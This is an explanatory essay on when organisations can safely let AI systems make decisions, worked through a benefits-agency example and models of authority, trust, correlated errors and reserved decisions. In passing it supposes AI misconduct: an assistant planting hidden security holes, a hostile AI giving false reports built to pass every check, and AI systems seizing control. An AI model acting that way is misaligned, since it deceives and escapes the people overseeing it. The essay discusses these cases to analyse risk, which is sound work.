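# What must be settled before decisions are delegated to AI systems

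## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI system

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting it make a choice that a person or an organisation would otherwise make. Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies have done this for years. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, listed systems that decided who got insurance, a loan or a job, produced risk scores for parole and sentencing, and administered social services. Many of those systems turned a person's data into a score. Newer ones, built on large language models, can also read a file, write out reasons and act on the result, so an organisation can now delegate decisions that it could not have reduced to a score.

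In writing on delegation, the principal is the party that holds a power to decide and hands it over, such as a minister, a company board or a single official. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether the principal has handed anything over, because "we use AI in our decisions" can describe several quite different ways of working.

### One claim, four arrangements

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability allowance. The law lets a caseworker at the benefits agency grant the allowance if the injury will keep the claimant from working for at least a year. The file contains sixty pages of medical notes, and two of the doctors disagree.

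In the most limited arrangement, the AI system only provides information. It summarises the notes and reports that, say, 70 per cent of past claimants with similar records were still off work after a year. The caseworker must then judge whether this claimant is more like the 70 per cent or the other 30 before deciding the claim. The system already has some influence, because a caseworker who reads only the summary won't know what it left out.

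The system might instead recommend an outcome, such as refusal, and give three paragraphs of reasons. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper on companies that buy AI for decision support, treats this move from prediction to recommendation as the important step. A prediction is one input to a decision, whereas a recommendation proposes an action and justifies it. The caseworker now checks a view instead of forming one. They can agree in a moment, but to disagree they must go back to the sixty pages and write a better argument.

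Under the sign-off arrangement, the system makes the decision and drafts the letter, and the refusal takes effect when the caseworker confirms it. The caseworker can do little more than veto the decision. Some designs go further and let the refusal take effect unless someone objects by a deadline, so a refusal can take effect because staff were too busy to review it.

Finally, the system decides alone. The letter goes out, and no one at the agency looks at the claim unless the claimant appeals. People still shaped the result, but earlier and in general terms, when they chose the system's objective, its data and the point at which doubt counts against a claimant.

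Caetano and colleagues describe how this last change affects an organisation. In an ordinary company, the board sets a strategy, managers turn it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules and use discretion where the rules don't cover a case. With automated decisions, developers encode the managers' objectives, and the system works out the detailed rules from data and applies them. Managers must therefore state what they want much more exactly than they would for staff, who can usually guess what a vague instruction means. The guide also warned that all discretion disappears. That was fair for the scoring models of 2022 but is less so for a language model, which can respond to an unusual file. However, any remaining discretion now lies with the system, and the agency's managers may have no readable rule to inspect.

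### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) gives the standard account of how someone can keep the right to decide but lose control of the decision. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

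The explanation lies in who knows what. In their model a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. Write *p* for the probability that the principal becomes informed and *a* for the probability that the subordinate does. An informed principal picks the best project and gains *B*. An uninformed principal accepts the proposal of an informed subordinate, which is worth only α*B* on average, where α measures how closely the two parties' interests match and lies between 0 and 1. Becoming informed costs the principal *c*(*p*), a cost that climbs steeply as *p* approaches certainty. The principal's expected payoff is then:

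*pB* + (1 − *p*)*a*α*B* − *c*(*p*)

The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority, which make up a share (1 − *p*)*a* of the total. At the benefits agency, if the caseworker properly studies one file in ten and the system produces a well-founded recommendation on every file, the system controls nine decisions in ten, although the caseworker signs all of them.

The caseworker who rubber-stamps in this model is being sensible rather than lazy. Some of the available projects are very bad, so an uninformed principal who overrules the subordinate is likely to pick something worse. Telling officials to be more independent will therefore do little unless they also get time to learn about the case. Aghion and Tirole attribute the loss of control to causes familiar to anyone at a benefits agency, including overload and urgency. Their examples are company directors and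 thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved and then have little choice but to accept it.

An official who approves every recommendation unread keeps only formal authority. An official who reads every file carefully and agrees every time keeps real authority too, but the approval record looks the same in both cases. Expertise does not seem to be much protection against losing real authority. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, professional analysts chose the option that an AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

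Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI imperfectly in one respect. Their subordinate is a person whose private interests, a career to advance and a preference for less work, pull α below 1. An AI system has no career, but its recommendations can still diverge from what the agency wants because another company trained it. Park argues that the vendor's training sets a range within which an AI model's recommendations can move, and that a customer's instructions can shift them within that range but cannot widen it.

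Park quantifies the difficulty using a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. A model that favours an option 90 per cent of the time under neutral wording has to move 0.51 units to reach even odds. At 99 per cent, the distance is 1.61 units, roughly three times as far. In Park's experiments, an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) became much less able to change its recommendation after this training, even when the circumstances gave legitimate reasons to do so. Some of the real authority that a caseworker gives up may therefore pass to a vendor that has no role in administering the benefit.

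### Why an AI system is not a delegate in law

Lawyers use "delegate" more narrowly. A minister who delegates a power to an official gives that official legal authority to exercise it, and the official also takes on duties. Caetano and colleagues note that they do not use the word in this sense, because algorithms are not legal subjects.

The algorithm lacks legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. Human beings and companies have it, which is why a company can own a building, sign a contract and be a defendant in court. An AI system can do none of these things, so the warehouse worker cannot sue it for a wrongful refusal, and it has no money to pay damages. A court cannot fine it or send it to prison. The agency can retrain the system or switch it off, which may prevent the next error, but neither step punishes anyone for the last one.

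Formal authority therefore cannot pass to the system, even if the agency's managers intend it to. If the system refuses the claim on its own, the law must treat the refusal either as the act of a person or public body or as no valid decision. A minister who properly delegates to an official gives the power to decide to someone who can be held accountable for using it. But when an agency lets an AI system decide, the system controls the outcome while the legal power and liability must remain with people who may never have seen the file.

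### Handing off decisions and handing off trust

Discussions of much more capable AI make the same separation under different names. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes two things that people treat as one when they talk about "handing over to AI". Kokotajlo is one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if people could still object. Kokotajlo's small-scale example is a programmer who gives a coding assistant a general goal and then presses the tab key to accept whatever it suggests, unless the suggestion is absurd enough to spot in two seconds. In a trust handoff, AI systems could do grave harm if they chose to, and people rely on them not to. Kokotajlo's example of this is a programmer whose assistant has written most of a codebase and could have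 planted security holes without the programmer noticing.

People can hand off a decision while keeping the right to veto it. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour would do best to study the vizier. This is a practical test for real authority, and it also applies to the benefits agency. If the best way to predict what will happen to a claim is to study the system and ignore the caseworker, the agency has handed off the decision.

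On a small scale, it is ordinary for a system to make all the decisions without being able to seize control. An AI system could decide every disability claim while a separate office made the payments, auditors reopened a sample of files and a tribunal heard appeals. The agency would need to trust the system very little, unless it could also alter payment records undetected. Kokotajlo, however, finds it hard to imagine AI systems making all of society's important decisions while remaining unable to seize control.

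One reader of the post suggested adding an "epistemic handoff", in which a president makes every decision personally but relies on briefings written by an AI system, and so may in effect have handed off the decisions. The same applies to the caseworker who reads only the summary, so the "information" arrangement is not safe merely because a person makes the final choice. Another reader found the idea of a trust handoff unclear. A company's employees could wreck the company if they all decided to, yet it would be strange to say that the shareholders had handed them trust, given how strongly society discourages such behavior. Kokotajlo accepted the point and asked for better terms. The objection is weaker if one treats both handoffs as matters of degree, as Kokotajlo does, and asks which systems could do the harm and how easily. The terms also cover AI companies and governments that let AI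 systems direct research or strategy, where the stakes are far higher and people disagree sharply about whether this should happen at all.

### How much AI systems now do unaided

Software and AI research provide the best measurements, because the companies that build AI systems also use them most heavily. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR defines the length of a task as the time human testers need to complete it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the November update found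 continued gains on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the results useful.

Companies' internal figures are more modest than benchmark estimates. Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Naam (2026) calculates, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that at an 80 per cent success rate, estimates based on METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI observes in its own work. Workplace tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so the company figures are probably the better guide to what an organisation could delegate now.

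People also still start most of the work. Kharazian's *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026) found that Sundays accounted for only 6.3 per cent of businesses' weekly AI use in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sundays' share of company card transactions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system, and that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

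But a person who starts a task does not necessarily decide what happens in it. An agent that works for several hours makes many small choices that people may not have time to review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. This is the situation of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal, and it suggests that real authority can shift to agents without anyone deciding that it should.

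### Three questions and two kinds of precondition

An agency considering whether to let an AI system decide disability claims must answer three questions. The first is which decisions the system may make; perhaps it may grant claims but not refuse them. The second is on whose authority and at whose risk the system would act. To answer this, the agency must establish which person or body holds the power to decide claims, whether they may delegate it, and who pays when a claim is wrongly refused. The third is whether the agency needs these answers before it switches the system on or can find them as it goes.

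People who say that something "must be settled first" can mean either of two things. They may mean a strict precondition, which rules out delegation until it is met. If a statute says that only a human official may refuse a claim, an agency cannot delegate refusals to an AI system, however accurate the system is. Or they may mean a condition that makes delegation safer, which can be weighed against the benefits of going ahead without it. Testing the system on another thousand old files would reduce the number of wrongful refusals, but an agency with a two-year backlog might reasonably begin with fewer tests if claimants are suffering from the wait.

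How much a requirement restricts an agency can depend on how the agency uses the system. A rule that a person must decide each claim prevents the system from deciding alone but allows it to write summaries. It is less clear whether the rule allows a caseworker to sign off on the system's decisions, since a caseworker who confirms four hundred refusals in an afternoon has in some sense decided them all.

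Sometimes a condition should be met before a decision is delegated because it may be impossible to meet later. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even large-scale delegation does not by itself amount to permanent loss of human control, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. An agency that delegates decisions on claims can take them back if it has kept its experienced caseworkers, but may need years to do so if it has dismissed them. It can also set up a compensation scheme later and pay the people it wrongly refused. But if it did not record from the start which version of the system refused which claim, and on what evidence, it may never find out who those people were.

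## When delegation is expected to give better decisions

The usual reason for letting an AI system decide is that it makes fewer mistakes than people do. But even an accurate system may aim at something slightly different from what the agency wants, and it may make decisions that the agency would never have faced. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) combines these considerations in a single model of when to delegate.

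In the model, the principal must choose whether to delegate before knowing how the agent will decide. The principal is uncertain about the agent's accuracy (how close its probabilities are to the truth), its values (how well its aims match the principal's) and its reach (the options and problems it will meet). Both parties assign probabilities to possible states, and each chooses the option with the highest expected value according to its own probabilities and values. A state includes facts about the agent as well as the world, so "the claimant can't work, and the system is 80 per cent sure of it" and "the claimant can't work, and the system thinks otherwise" are different states. The principal values delegation by working out what the agent would choose in each state, judging the result by the principal's own standards, and averaging over the states, weighted by their probabilities.

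Economists had asked similar questions about human subordinates. Park cites a 2002 result by Wouter Dessein that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues object that the older models assume the principal knows how far the agent's preferences diverge, and that nobody can assume this about an AI system.

### Same values, different beliefs

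The paper's first example has two equally likely states, which at the benefits agency could be that a claimant qualifies for the allowance or does not. Granting the claim gains 1 if the claimant qualifies and loses 1 if not, and refusing it does the reverse. If the agency knows nothing more, either choice has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

Now suppose the system shares the agency's values but knows more. When the claimant qualifies, the system gives that a probability of 80 per cent. It therefore values granting at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and refusing at −0.6, so it grants. When the claimant does not qualify, it is 90 per cent confident of that, so it values refusing at 0.8 and refuses. Delegation is worth 1 because the system chooses correctly in both states. It is never certain, but it always gives the true state a probability above 50 per cent, which is enough for this decision.

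A system's confidence alone would not be enough to justify delegating to it. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes an "anti-expert" that is always 80 per cent confident of the wrong state. An agency that delegated to it would lose 1 every time, although it would express about as much confidence as the good system.

### Valuing an agent and totally trusting it

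Herrmann and colleagues say a principal "values" an agent if, for every possible decision, the principal expects to do at least as well by delegating as by picking any option directly. Dorst and colleagues compare this to granting a power of attorney over everything.

The second definition concerns beliefs. A principal "totally trusts" an agent if, for any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*:

E[*X* | agent expects *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

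Here E stands for the principal's own estimate, and the vertical bar means "after learning that". Let *X* be the amount, in thousands, that a retraining course would add to a claimant's earnings. If the agency learns only that the system expects *X* to be at least 12, the agency's own estimate must then be at least 12 too, though it need not match the system's exact figure.

Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal who shares the agent's values is willing to delegate every decision to the agent if and only if the principal totally trusts the agent.

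To see why trust is necessary, suppose it fails, so that the agency expects only 10 from the course on learning that the system expects at least 12. If the alternative is a sure payment of just under 12, the system picks the course exactly when it expects at least 12 from it. The agency expects only 10 in those cases, so it would expect to do better by taking the payment every time.

The opposite direction is easy to check for two options, A and B. If the system picks A, it expects the value of A minus the value of B to be at least zero. By total trust, the agency expects the same once it learns this. So the agency expects to do at least as well by letting the system choose as by always taking B, and the same argument works against always taking A. The proof for more than two options takes more work.

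Total trust is a demanding condition. Dorst and colleagues show that it is equivalent to expecting the agent's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, and it covers every question that could matter to a decision. They point out that people normally defer only on certain questions. For example, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether last week's bananas are still fit to eat. Similarly, an agency might reasonably trust a system on back injuries and have no view about its accuracy on housing law.

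### When values may differ

Willingness to delegate everything requires more when the agent may also want different things from the principal. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal is willing to delegate everything to such an agent if and only if the agent shares every strict preference between two actions that the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants.

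A claims system that treated a wrongful payment as slightly worse than the agency does would fail this test. It would refuse some borderline claim that the agency would still grant with full knowledge of the system's beliefs and values. One such disagreement is enough, because the theorem allows actions to be combined freely. We can then construct a decision in which the two options differ only when the agent has those particular beliefs and values. In that case the agent picks the option the principal likes less, and no gain elsewhere in the decision offsets the loss.

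The proof also assumes that an indifferent agent might choose either option, that at least one guaranteed outcome is better than another, and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. The agent in the two-state example does not meet the last condition. Its beliefs depend on which state is actual, so if it is unsure of the state, it is also unsure of its own beliefs.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment, which helps explain why full automation may be unwise even when systems are capable. This holds if "universal" means that the principal never expects to lose on any decision. But the theorem does not measure how much the principal would lose, so a system could fail the test because of one rare and trivial disagreement. An agency that cared about its results over a whole year would have no reason to reject the system for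 that.

### Why a narrow remit tolerates disagreement

Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show how much easier the requirement is to meet when the agent decides only one kind of question. A ticket costs *x* dollars and pays 1 dollar if it rains tomorrow. Alice, the principal, thinks rain is 50 per cent likely and does not yet know the price. A forecaster who shares her values will put the chance at either 60 or 40 per cent. Alice thinks the forecaster is far too cautious. If the forecast is 60 per cent, she would be sure it will rain, and if it is 40 per cent, she would be sure it won't.

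If the ticket costs less than 40 cents, the forecaster buys it whatever the forecast, and Alice would buy it too. If it costs more than 60 cents, neither buys. Between those prices, the forecaster buys only when it is going to rain. At 50 cents, delegating is worth an average of 25 cents to Alice, while choosing for herself is worth nothing. She therefore never does worse by delegating and sometimes does better.

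Yet if the ticket costs 90 cents and the forecast is 60 per cent, Alice would want to buy and the forecaster would refuse. Their disagreement does her no harm, because without the forecast she would have refused too.

The harm appears when the remit widens to include a second ticket, which also costs 90 cents but is refunded unless the forecast is 60 per cent. Alice would buy this ticket, because half the time she gets her money back and half the time she makes 10 cents. The forecaster turns it down, so delegation now costs her an average of 5 cents. The forecaster is no worse than before, but the wider remit includes a decision on which the disagreement matters.

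The rain bet is also a counterexample to a common argument for deferring to AI, which Lange (2025) calls the track-record argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. On this argument, if a source is reliably more accurate than its user, the user should replace their own judgement with the source's, because any mixture of the two risks lowering accuracy. The forecaster is more accurate than Alice, but she knows something about the forecaster that the forecaster does not. If she could hear the forecast and then decide for herself, she would do better than by delegating. Lange also rejects wholesale replacement and recommends treating an AI system's output as one reason among others. In a case like Alice's, delegating the decision instead of asking for advice has to be justified by something other than accuracy, such as the time it would take her to consider every ticket.

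### Reach

So far we have assumed that the agent faces the same decisions the principal would have faced. In practice, a more capable agent will face different ones, and a principal usually has to delegate before knowing which problems will come up. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compare the distribution of problems the principal would face with the distribution the agent would face.

In one example, Alice can open any of three boxes, whose average payoffs are 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the third one shut, so her expected payoff is 0.67 per box. Bob has the same beliefs and values, so he judges the boxes no better than she does, but he can also open two further boxes worth 2.5 and 5, and his expected payoff is 1.9 per box. Alice should delegate to him even if he charges a fee, as long as it is below about 1.23 per box. The fee makes Bob's interests partly misaligned with hers, but she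 gains more from his access to the extra boxes than she loses by paying him.

Greater reach can also make the results of delegation worse. Suppose Bob has the original three boxes and, in place of the two good ones, a negotiation that Alice would never have entered, where the best possible outcome is a loss of 5. His average falls to −0.75, even though he makes every choice correctly. A benefits system with access to payroll and bank records might find people who were entitled to the allowance but had never applied. It could also use those records to wrongly accuse a claimant of fraud, an error that a caseworker who had only sixty pages of medical notes could not make.

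An agency should therefore be suspicious of a test that runs the system on old files and compares its answers with the caseworkers'. Such a test measures accuracy on the agency's existing problems but leaves out any new ones the system would bring.

### One flaw in 100,000 decisions

If both parties face the same problems, the principal need only compare the expected total cost of each party's errors and delegate if the agent's is lower. Suppose the agency decides 100,000 claims a year and each error costs 1,000. If caseworkers err in 5 per cent of claims, their errors cost 5 million a year. If the AI system errs in 2 per cent, its errors cost 2 million, so delegation appears to save 3 million a year.

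This calculation uses only averages. Caseworkers mostly make separate mistakes, so if errors are independent across claims, the yearly total will nearly always be between about 4,860 and 5,140. A single system applies the same reasoning to every claim. If an update makes it misapply the definition of incapacity, it will repeat that mistake on all 100,000 claims. In the worst case, this shared failure costs 100 million.

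Let *q* be the chance that such a flaw makes every decision in a year wrong. The system's expected cost is then:

(1 − *q*) × 2 million + *q* × 100 million = 2 million + *q* × 98 million

This reaches the caseworkers' 5 million when *q* is 3/98. So a system that makes fewer than half as many errors as the caseworkers in ordinary years loses its whole advantage if it has about a 3 per cent chance of failing completely.

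Few real flaws would make every decision wrong. A flaw that affects fewer claims has to be more likely before it cancels the saving:

| Share of the year's decisions that are wrong if the flaw occurs | Cost in that year | Chance of the flaw that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 million | 3.1% |
| 50% | 50 million | 6.3% |
| 20% | 20 million | 16.7% |
| 10% | 10 million | 37.5% |

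Quick detection helps a great deal. If the agency noticed a total failure after 10,000 claims and gave the rest of the year's work back to its caseworkers, the bad year would cost 14.5 million, and *q* could be as high as 24 per cent before the advantage disappeared. This assumes that the agency still employs the caseworkers and that somebody is checking. Checking also changes the error rates, in ways that depend on how people do it.

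Two adjustments have opposite effects on the comparison. Caseworkers can also fail together, for instance when head office sends them all a mistaken instruction, so a fair comparison gives them their own *q*. But errors that arrive all at once may cost more than 1,000 each, because appeals pile up and people go without money for longer. If each error in a year of total failure costs 2,000, a chance of about 1.5 per cent is enough.

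*q* is the difficult number to obtain. Testing on old files can establish the 2 per cent quite precisely, but it cannot reveal a flaw that appears only after an update or a change in the law. Experience doesn't help much either, because a system with a 3 per cent chance of total failure each year has a 74 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

### Whether several systems would fail separately

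An obvious precaution is to use several systems and let them vote, or to divide the claims among different vendors. How much this helps depends on whether the systems make different mistakes. If *N* decision-makers' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the group is worth about this many independent ones:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.70 between copies of a small language model in a simulated prediction market. By the formula, ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten together were no more accurate than one, and increasing the number to forty did not help. On many questions, either all the copies were right or all were wrong. Much of the correlation came from the stage of training that teaches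 a model which answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and also made the model more accurate.

Mixing model families brought the correlation down to 0.40, which made ten models worth about 2.2 independent ones. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which probably exaggerates how often models are wrong together. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the best system from each of three vendors may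 therefore give an agency less protection than it expects.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasting. On 568 questions about real events, errors by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the human range comes from separate research and because even forecasters who think independently will be wrong together when an event surprises everyone.

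Choosing AI systems for their differences can give a useful but limited reduction in errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by measuring how much better a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. Panels of five models chosen to be unlike one another on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels.

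*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why some shared errors persist. Some errors come from random choices made during training, and retraining with different random choices can remove them. Others come from gaps in the data. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 has a rare condition that qualifies them for the allowance, and the training set contains 1,000 randomly chosen files. The chance that none of those files involves the condition is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If none does, every model trained on those files may refuse the same qualified people, and a vote among fifty such models would not help. An agency needs more data, rather than more models, to guard against this kind of error. With 5,000 files, the chance of missing the condition falls to 0.7 per cent.

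### Limiting what one system can affect

The agency could instead give the system fewer decisions. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this for a principal who does not know whether an AI system is helpful or hostile. In the paper's example, a risky medical treatment gains 1 for each patient who needs it and loses 1 for each who does not. The principal knows that 40 per cent of patients need it, and asks the AI how need relates to another attribute that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent.

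At best, the attribute identifies exactly the patients who need treatment, and the average gain is 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI falsely reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. The total still comes to 40 per cent, so the false report is consistent with everything the principal can check. The principal then treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient.

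Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit the share of patients whom the AI can influence. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI receives an attribute that separates 1 per cent of them from the rest, it can cause at most 1 per cent to be treated wrongly. The limit reduces the possible benefit as well as the possible harm. Even a limit that looks narrow can fail. When half of all patients need treatment, a small lie is enough to get the other 99 per cent treated.

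Under the same approach, the benefits agency would give the system 10,000 of its 100,000 claims. The expected saving would fall from 3 million to 300,000, and the worst year would cost 14.5 million instead of 100 million. The critical value of *q* would remain about 3 per cent, because the saving and the risk would shrink in proportion. A small remit therefore does not turn an expected loss into an expected gain. It makes sense for an agency that could survive a loss of 14.5 million but not one of 100 million, or that wants to learn more about the system before giving it more claims.

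### What the model assumes

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties have consistent preferences, but admit that real AI systems may not. A language model may rank two options differently when the wording or context changes. They reply that if universal delegation is hard to justify even with a consistent and well-understood agent, it will be harder still with an opaque one. This defends their restrictive theorem well, but gives less support to their more permissive conclusion that limited delegation can be rational despite misalignment. That conclusion relies on the agent continuing to behave roughly as it did when the principal assessed it.

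The model also requires the principal to know the range of problems that will arise and how likely each one is. Delegation can itself change that range. Once claimants and their advisers learn which phrases the system responds to, they will start putting those phrases in their files. Lange suggests some practical signs that a past record no longer applies. A user should withhold or reconsider deference when a case lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, when errors recur, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider. Herrmann and colleagues propose that a principal could also learn by trial and error, delegating some decisions and comparing results. They accept that this suits repeatable, low-stakes decisions, not those where failures are rare and severe, and their simulations reliably settled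 on the right policy only when payoffs did not vary much.

A further assumption is that there is one principal with one set of values. Suppose 4,000 of the caseworkers' 5,000 errors are wrongful grants and 1,000 are wrongful refusals, while all 2,000 of the system's errors are wrongful refusals. At 1,000 per error, the agency still saves 3 million, but delegation doubles the number of disabled people wrongly denied an allowance. A finance ministry and a disability ministry could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether to delegate, because they weigh the two kinds of error differently.

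The claimants' interests enter the calculation only to the extent that the principal cares about them. They did not choose the system or agree to bear its errors, and some would object to it even if it made none. Several organisations can also harm the same person through choices that are each sensible on their own. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random and independently, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the gap overstates the injustice. But all 20 firms could turn away a suitable applicant whom the models underrate, and no single firm's estimate of the benefits of delegation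 would include that harm.

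## Decisions that law and ethics reserve for people

A reserved decision is one that a law or principle requires a person to make, however accurate the AI is. The case for reserving it therefore has to rest on something other than accuracy. For example, some people would object to an AI system deciding disability claims even if it never made a mistake, so a comparison of error rates can't settle their objection.

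*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), a paper on digital government, proposes a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement in context. It would require a person to take part in making each of these decisions and be accountable for it. The paper also calls for continuous monitoring to catch problems that cannot be seen in any single decision.

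That list combines several arguments, each covering a different set of decisions. A council that issues a parking fine is using coercive power, but it can refund the fine. A private surgeon who removes the wrong kidney has done something irreversible without using any public power.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The benefits agency can pay arrears to someone it wrongly refused, but it can't give back a home they lost while waiting. Nobody can compensate a person killed by a weapon. The arithmetical case for keeping people in charge of decisions that can cause such irreversible harm is weaker than one might expect.

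Let *e* be the chance of a wrong decision, *H* the harm it does, and *r* the share of that harm that appeals and compensation can later repair. The expected lasting harm per decision is then:

*e* × (1 − *r*) × *H*

At the earlier error rates of 5 per cent for caseworkers and 2 per cent for the system, if appeals repair nine tenths of the harm, the lasting harm is 0.005*H* with caseworkers and 0.002*H* with the system. If appeals repair nothing, the figures are 0.05*H* and 0.02*H*. Irreversibility makes both ten times worse, so caseworkers still do two and a half times as much harm as the system. In 1,000 irreversible decisions, requiring a person to decide would add 30 irreparable mistakes, and in emergency medicine some of those would be deaths.

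Bail is the best-known example of people deciding worse than an algorithm. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), a paper on which tasks people should delegate, cites it to show that human performance is not always the upper limit. In research published in 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk. It could have cut pre-trial crime by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. These figures are estimates, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But if they are even roughly right, reserving bail decisions for unaided judges keeps many people in jail unnecessarily.

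Irreversibility can still favor leaving a decision to people. A flaw that affects many decisions does more damage if the agency cannot reverse the first thousand wrong ones after noticing it, and a low error rate on ordinary cases is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. However, better evidence could remove these doubts about how well the system will perform, so they justify a high standard of proof but not permanently reserving the decision for people.

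It can also be justified to let the system choose only the option that can be corrected later. For example, it might pay a doubtful claim for now, while only a person could refuse it. This works well when delay does little harm, but a stroke patient who waits for a consultant may lose abilities that no later decision can restore.

### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

People who lose a case often want an explanation from someone they can argue with. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) describes a dispute between "humanists" and "machinists" over whether people have a right to a human decision. The humanists argue that AI is too opaque to give the kind of explanation that such decisions require. The machinists answer that people have a right only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it, which Cox calls the Better Decision Argument.

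Opacity is a weaker objection to AI decisions than it was, because a language model can write out reasons on request. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) makes an argument that doesn't depend on opacity. It follows the philosopher Robert Brandom in treating an assertion as an action, and concludes that only a moral agent, someone who can be responsible for what they do, can give or evaluate reasons. On this view, when an AI system writes a letter refusing a claim, the letter may contain sentences that look like reasons, but nobody has given the claimant any unless an official takes responsibility for them. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Afrouzi, 2024) makes the related objection that AI judges cannot supply a normative rationale, which would hold even if they never made a mistake.

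The machinists can reply that a claimant who is wrongly refused still can't pay the rent, however courteous the explanation, and that officials don't always state their real reasons. People also accept some decisions that come with no individual reasons. A popular school that allocates places by lottery can explain why it uses a lottery but not why a particular child lost, and many parents would still prefer this to a head teacher picking favourites.

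But a lottery is acceptable partly because losing it implies nothing about the child. A prison sentence or a dismissal for misconduct passes judgement on someone, and it is hard to see how that can be done properly if no person does the judging. Requiring an answerable person seems justified here even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate, but how much accuracy to give up is a separate question. If judges wrongly jailed 5 defendants in 100 and a system wrongly jailed 2, insisting on judges would mean wrongly jailing 3 more people in every 100. Courts might let each defendant choose, since the reasons are owed to them, but errors also affect victims and the public.

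The argument in *The Testimony Gap* still allows many uses of AI. A thermometer asserts nothing, but a doctor can rely on its reading and take responsibility for doing so. An official could use an AI system's output in the same way, provided the output is something an instrument can measure.

### Robbins on describing and judging

In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that people must establish that an output is suitable to delegate before they work out how to control the machine that produces it. Much of the literature on "meaningful human control" skips this step, in his view, because it takes the machine's task as given and then discusses where to place a person in the process or how to make the machine explainable.

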